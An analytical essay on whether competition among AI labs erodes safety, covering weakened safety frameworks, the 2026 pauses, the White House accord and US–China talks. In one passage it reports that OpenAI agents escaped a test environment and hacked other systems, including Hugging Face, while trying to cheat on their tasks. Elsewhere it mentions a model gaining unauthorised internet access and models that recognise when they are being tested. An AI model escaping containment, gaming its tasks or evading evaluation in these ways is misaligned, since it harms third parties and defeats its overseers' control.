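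Figures on safety spending are poor, though spending should be the simplest measure of safety effort. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had obtained by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share of computing power.

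Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, up from an estimated 400 or so in 2022. But AI companies also grew quickly, with OpenAI alone going from a few hundred employees to several thousand, so safety's share of the industry's effort may have fallen. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he doesn't give a percentage. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because training on human ratings makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count that training as either safety work or product development. The available numbers do not show whether safety spending has kept up with the danger.

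Twelve companies published or updated AI safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few governments had begun to turn some practices into law. It also found that rapid development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that companies have reasons to keep important safety information to themselves. Outsiders therefore struggle to check whether a voluntary promise is working. Pre-release tests have also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

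Labs did take some costly precautions. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May with Claude Opus 4. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so this is good evidence that labs become more careful as the stakes rise. But the safeguards cost Anthropic money and annoyed some customers, whereas models of the race are about time, and Anthropic still released the model.

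In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, the clause made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful rival.

### Promises under pressure, 2025 and early 2026

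In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Investors and suppliers of computing power were paying for ever larger training runs, they argued, and would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. The Midas Project, which quotes the prediction, tracks what companies have done with their frameworks since. Three of its cases concern particular releases:

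| Company | What it had promised | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misalignment once a model reached a "High" level of hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level in February 2026, while conceding that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
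| Google | To evaluate a model again when an update brings meaningful new abilities | Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 and relied on the evaluation of an earlier model, although the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The earlier evaluation still applied, and further tests had confirmed that the model was safe |

The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list cannot show how often companies keep them. Whether OpenAI and Google broke their rules also depends on how one reads those rules. But each company interpreted its own rule, with no independent body able to overrule it, and each chose a reading that allowed the release. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure whether a model could work alone for long periods, so it could not be sure that the model fell outside the rule.

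From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need protections that it could not yet provide. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it will delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

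This is almost exactly what the race models predict, because a lab has to keep the promise only while it leads. Under the new policy, two labs that were tied could each proceed with a model they both considered dangerous without breaking their promises.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for the change. He said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had judged unreasonably under this pressure, but he argued that a weaker promise might produce more honest testing. The pressure he described came from rivals who would have kept building, so his explanation also supports the view that competition works against unilateral restraint.

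Laws have not yet closed this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project found that Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, wrote a thinner document for this purpose instead of submitting its detailed voluntary policy. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, so an auditor could find that Anthropic had obeyed the law without learning much about whether its models were safe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

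Around the time it weakened its pause promise, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. According to Axios, OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think the deal leaves wide room for military use.

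This episode partly supports both views of competition. Anthropic gave up a powerful customer, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, so the public rewarded restraint it could see. But the military still got an AI supplier. Anthropic was also limiting how people could use a finished product, which does not slow development of the next one.

### Accidents, pauses and a call to slow down

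On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many employees of the competing companies evidently wanted someone to make it possible to slow down. This is easier to explain if they felt trapped in the race than if competition was already making their companies careful.

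That summer, OpenAI lost control of a large group of AI agents. The agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked other computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

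OpenAI then slowed down twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

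These pauses count against the simplest version of the race view, because OpenAI stopped without any promise that its rivals would. But they were short. In Gan's model, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, so an 11-day halt would lower it by about 1%. A lab might accept that loss just to avoid another embarrassing accident. OpenAI's caution also came late. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other companies.

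Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Besides the accident, he cited how sharply AI progress had sped up since roughly the summer, which he thought was mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. His essay proposes three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

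We learn more from that choice than from the appeal itself. Evaluators inside a company can find and report problems while the company keeps working at full speed. Amodei made the steps that would delay work depend on what other companies and governments did.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him that AI should slow down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the announcements. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private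 investors. The delay may have eased some shareholder pressure on OpenAI, but it did not slow the research.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did not accept that the labs were trapped. He told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since Amodei's company was the frontier. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, summarises the rest of Sacks's reply as telling the labs to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Sacks had a point about the leader, which can give up part of its lead for safety whenever it likes. But in Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched labs slows down alone, it achieves only about a quarter of what all three could achieve by slowing down together.

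Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but thought that someone else should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, so a slowdown that froze everyone's position would have suited it. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

### The November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

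In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the appeal into an outline for legislation. The proposed law would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. A "speed limit" would make a lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

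Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators by then. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that it was also following a 14-day version of the speed limit. Anthropic accepted this real delay before any rival had to do the same, which the race models do not predict for a lab level with its rivals. The delay is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei thinks the law should impose on everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much caution one lab felt able to exercise alone.

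Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making things harder for newcomers, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the summer, he had similarly accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier labs at a disadvantage.

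Whether the charge is fair depends on whom the rules would cover. Suppose that evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, an invented figure. That would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half for one with $100 million. A law that covered both would protect the larger company. If it covered only developers of the most capable models, the small company would pay nothing until it came close to the frontier, and the law would mainly hurt well-funded labs trying to catch up.

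Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. An incumbent trying to protect itself would usually oppose both. Amodei could be sincere and still stand to gain, as a careful restaurant gains when hygiene inspections close its dirtier rivals.

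Amodei also gave new evidence for the race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. The argument therefore depends on whether the practices that spread are worth more than the time lost, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards far too low for that.

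In October the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

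Anthropic deserves some credit for showing an outside group evidence that led to this criticism, which is how a race to the top should work. But the finding is worrying. If a company is safe mainly because its models are limited, it becomes less safe each time it improves them, unless it also improves its precautions.

### Washington's answer

Companies have often said that only governments can end the race. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not recommend a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

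When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing down, he refused, citing China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he added, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned about China, opposed a moratorium, and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. The labs were asking the government for a common rule because of their rivals, but it was refusing because of competition with China.

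The government's other decisions suggest that fear of China was not its only reason. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, calls the argument "a self-serving con" and points out that the same administration had reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, but the sales are hard to reconcile with a desperate national race. Domestic money is another possible explanation. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

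Hyams also disputes that a slowdown would hand China the lead. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and he argues that much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. This is plausible only while Chinese labs are behind, and nobody knows how far they could get by themselves. Amodei takes a middle position, that the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows.

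On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking other computers "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

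Officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

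Six rivals agreed to all this within weeks of a serious accident, which is more than a strict race to the bottom would produce. But the companies can easily afford auditors and committees, and because the accord does not limit speed, Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace. The accord's value will depend on who the auditors are and whether they can stop a release. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern about close ties between the industry and some evaluators, who also share investors and funders with it.

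### Other governments and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days before the accord. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council published nearly identical terms, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments planned the next exchange for November.

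A channel like this could prevent a disaster if one country's runaway AI attacked the other's computers and the attack looked deliberate. Like the companies in the accord, the two states cooperated on something that would not slow either of them down.

Even this modest agreement had to overcome suspicion. Chinese state media had accused Amodei of using a "cold war playbook". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The News International, said that American talk of safety had become so entangled with export controls that China was reluctant to discuss either. Amodei's own plan is to negotiate with China about safety while keeping advanced chips from it. In a trust dilemma, the country receiving such an offer may see the safety talks as another way to hold it back.

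China has regulated AI heavily at home despite the rivalry. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Hyams also lists rules on deepfakes and on protecting children, and a court ruling that companies cannot lay off workers on the grounds that AI will replace them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more control over AI because it could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

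China has evidently kept rules that slow its companies down, despite competition with the United States. But most of these rules protect political stability, and a chatbot could satisfy the censors while being badly misaligned. A non-binding official framework from 2024, revised in 2025, discusses people losing control of AI. China made its clearest commitment on a catastrophic risk in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

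Smaller powers have had little influence on the leaders. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a real limit on speed would have bound the companies that signed while leaving two of their main rivals free to race.

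### Why anyone held back

Labs showed restraint in 2026. Competition for careful customers is one possible reason, and accidents are another that fits the timing. OpenAI's first pause came in the same summer as the attack on Hugging Face, and its second was a direct response to another breach. Amodei named the attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. Wildavsky's theory of learning from mistakes predicts this response. It goes against Tan's model, in which a survivable disaster does not slow the race unless governments change the payoffs. However, accidents are an unreliable source of caution, since their effect may fade and the next one may be large.

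In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. With elections due on 3 November, politicians had an obvious reason to be seen acting, and a voluntary accord was an easy way to do that. Public pressure explains the White House's behaviour better than OpenAI's, because voters could not observe OpenAI's training runs and would hardly have noticed if the second pause had never happened.

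Companies may also restrain themselves to head off stricter laws, or help write laws they consider inevitable. This could explain part of the November plan, which Amodei published after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) describes the new members' appetite for heavy regulation, though any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Expected regulation explains the September appeal less well, because the president and the Speaker were both refusing to act at the time. The labs might have been looking ahead to the election, but they were asking for more regulation than Washington was then threatening.

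The remaining explanation is commercial advantage. Restraint helped Anthropic recruit staff and, after its dispute with the military, attract users. A slowdown would also have preserved its lead. But Altman and Musk supported the September call too, and a company that is behind has reason to oppose a freeze. They may have thought it would never happen, and so risked nothing by supporting it. Investors seem to have taken the possibility more seriously, since they sold AI shares. If talk of danger were only advertising for powerful products, those shares should have risen.
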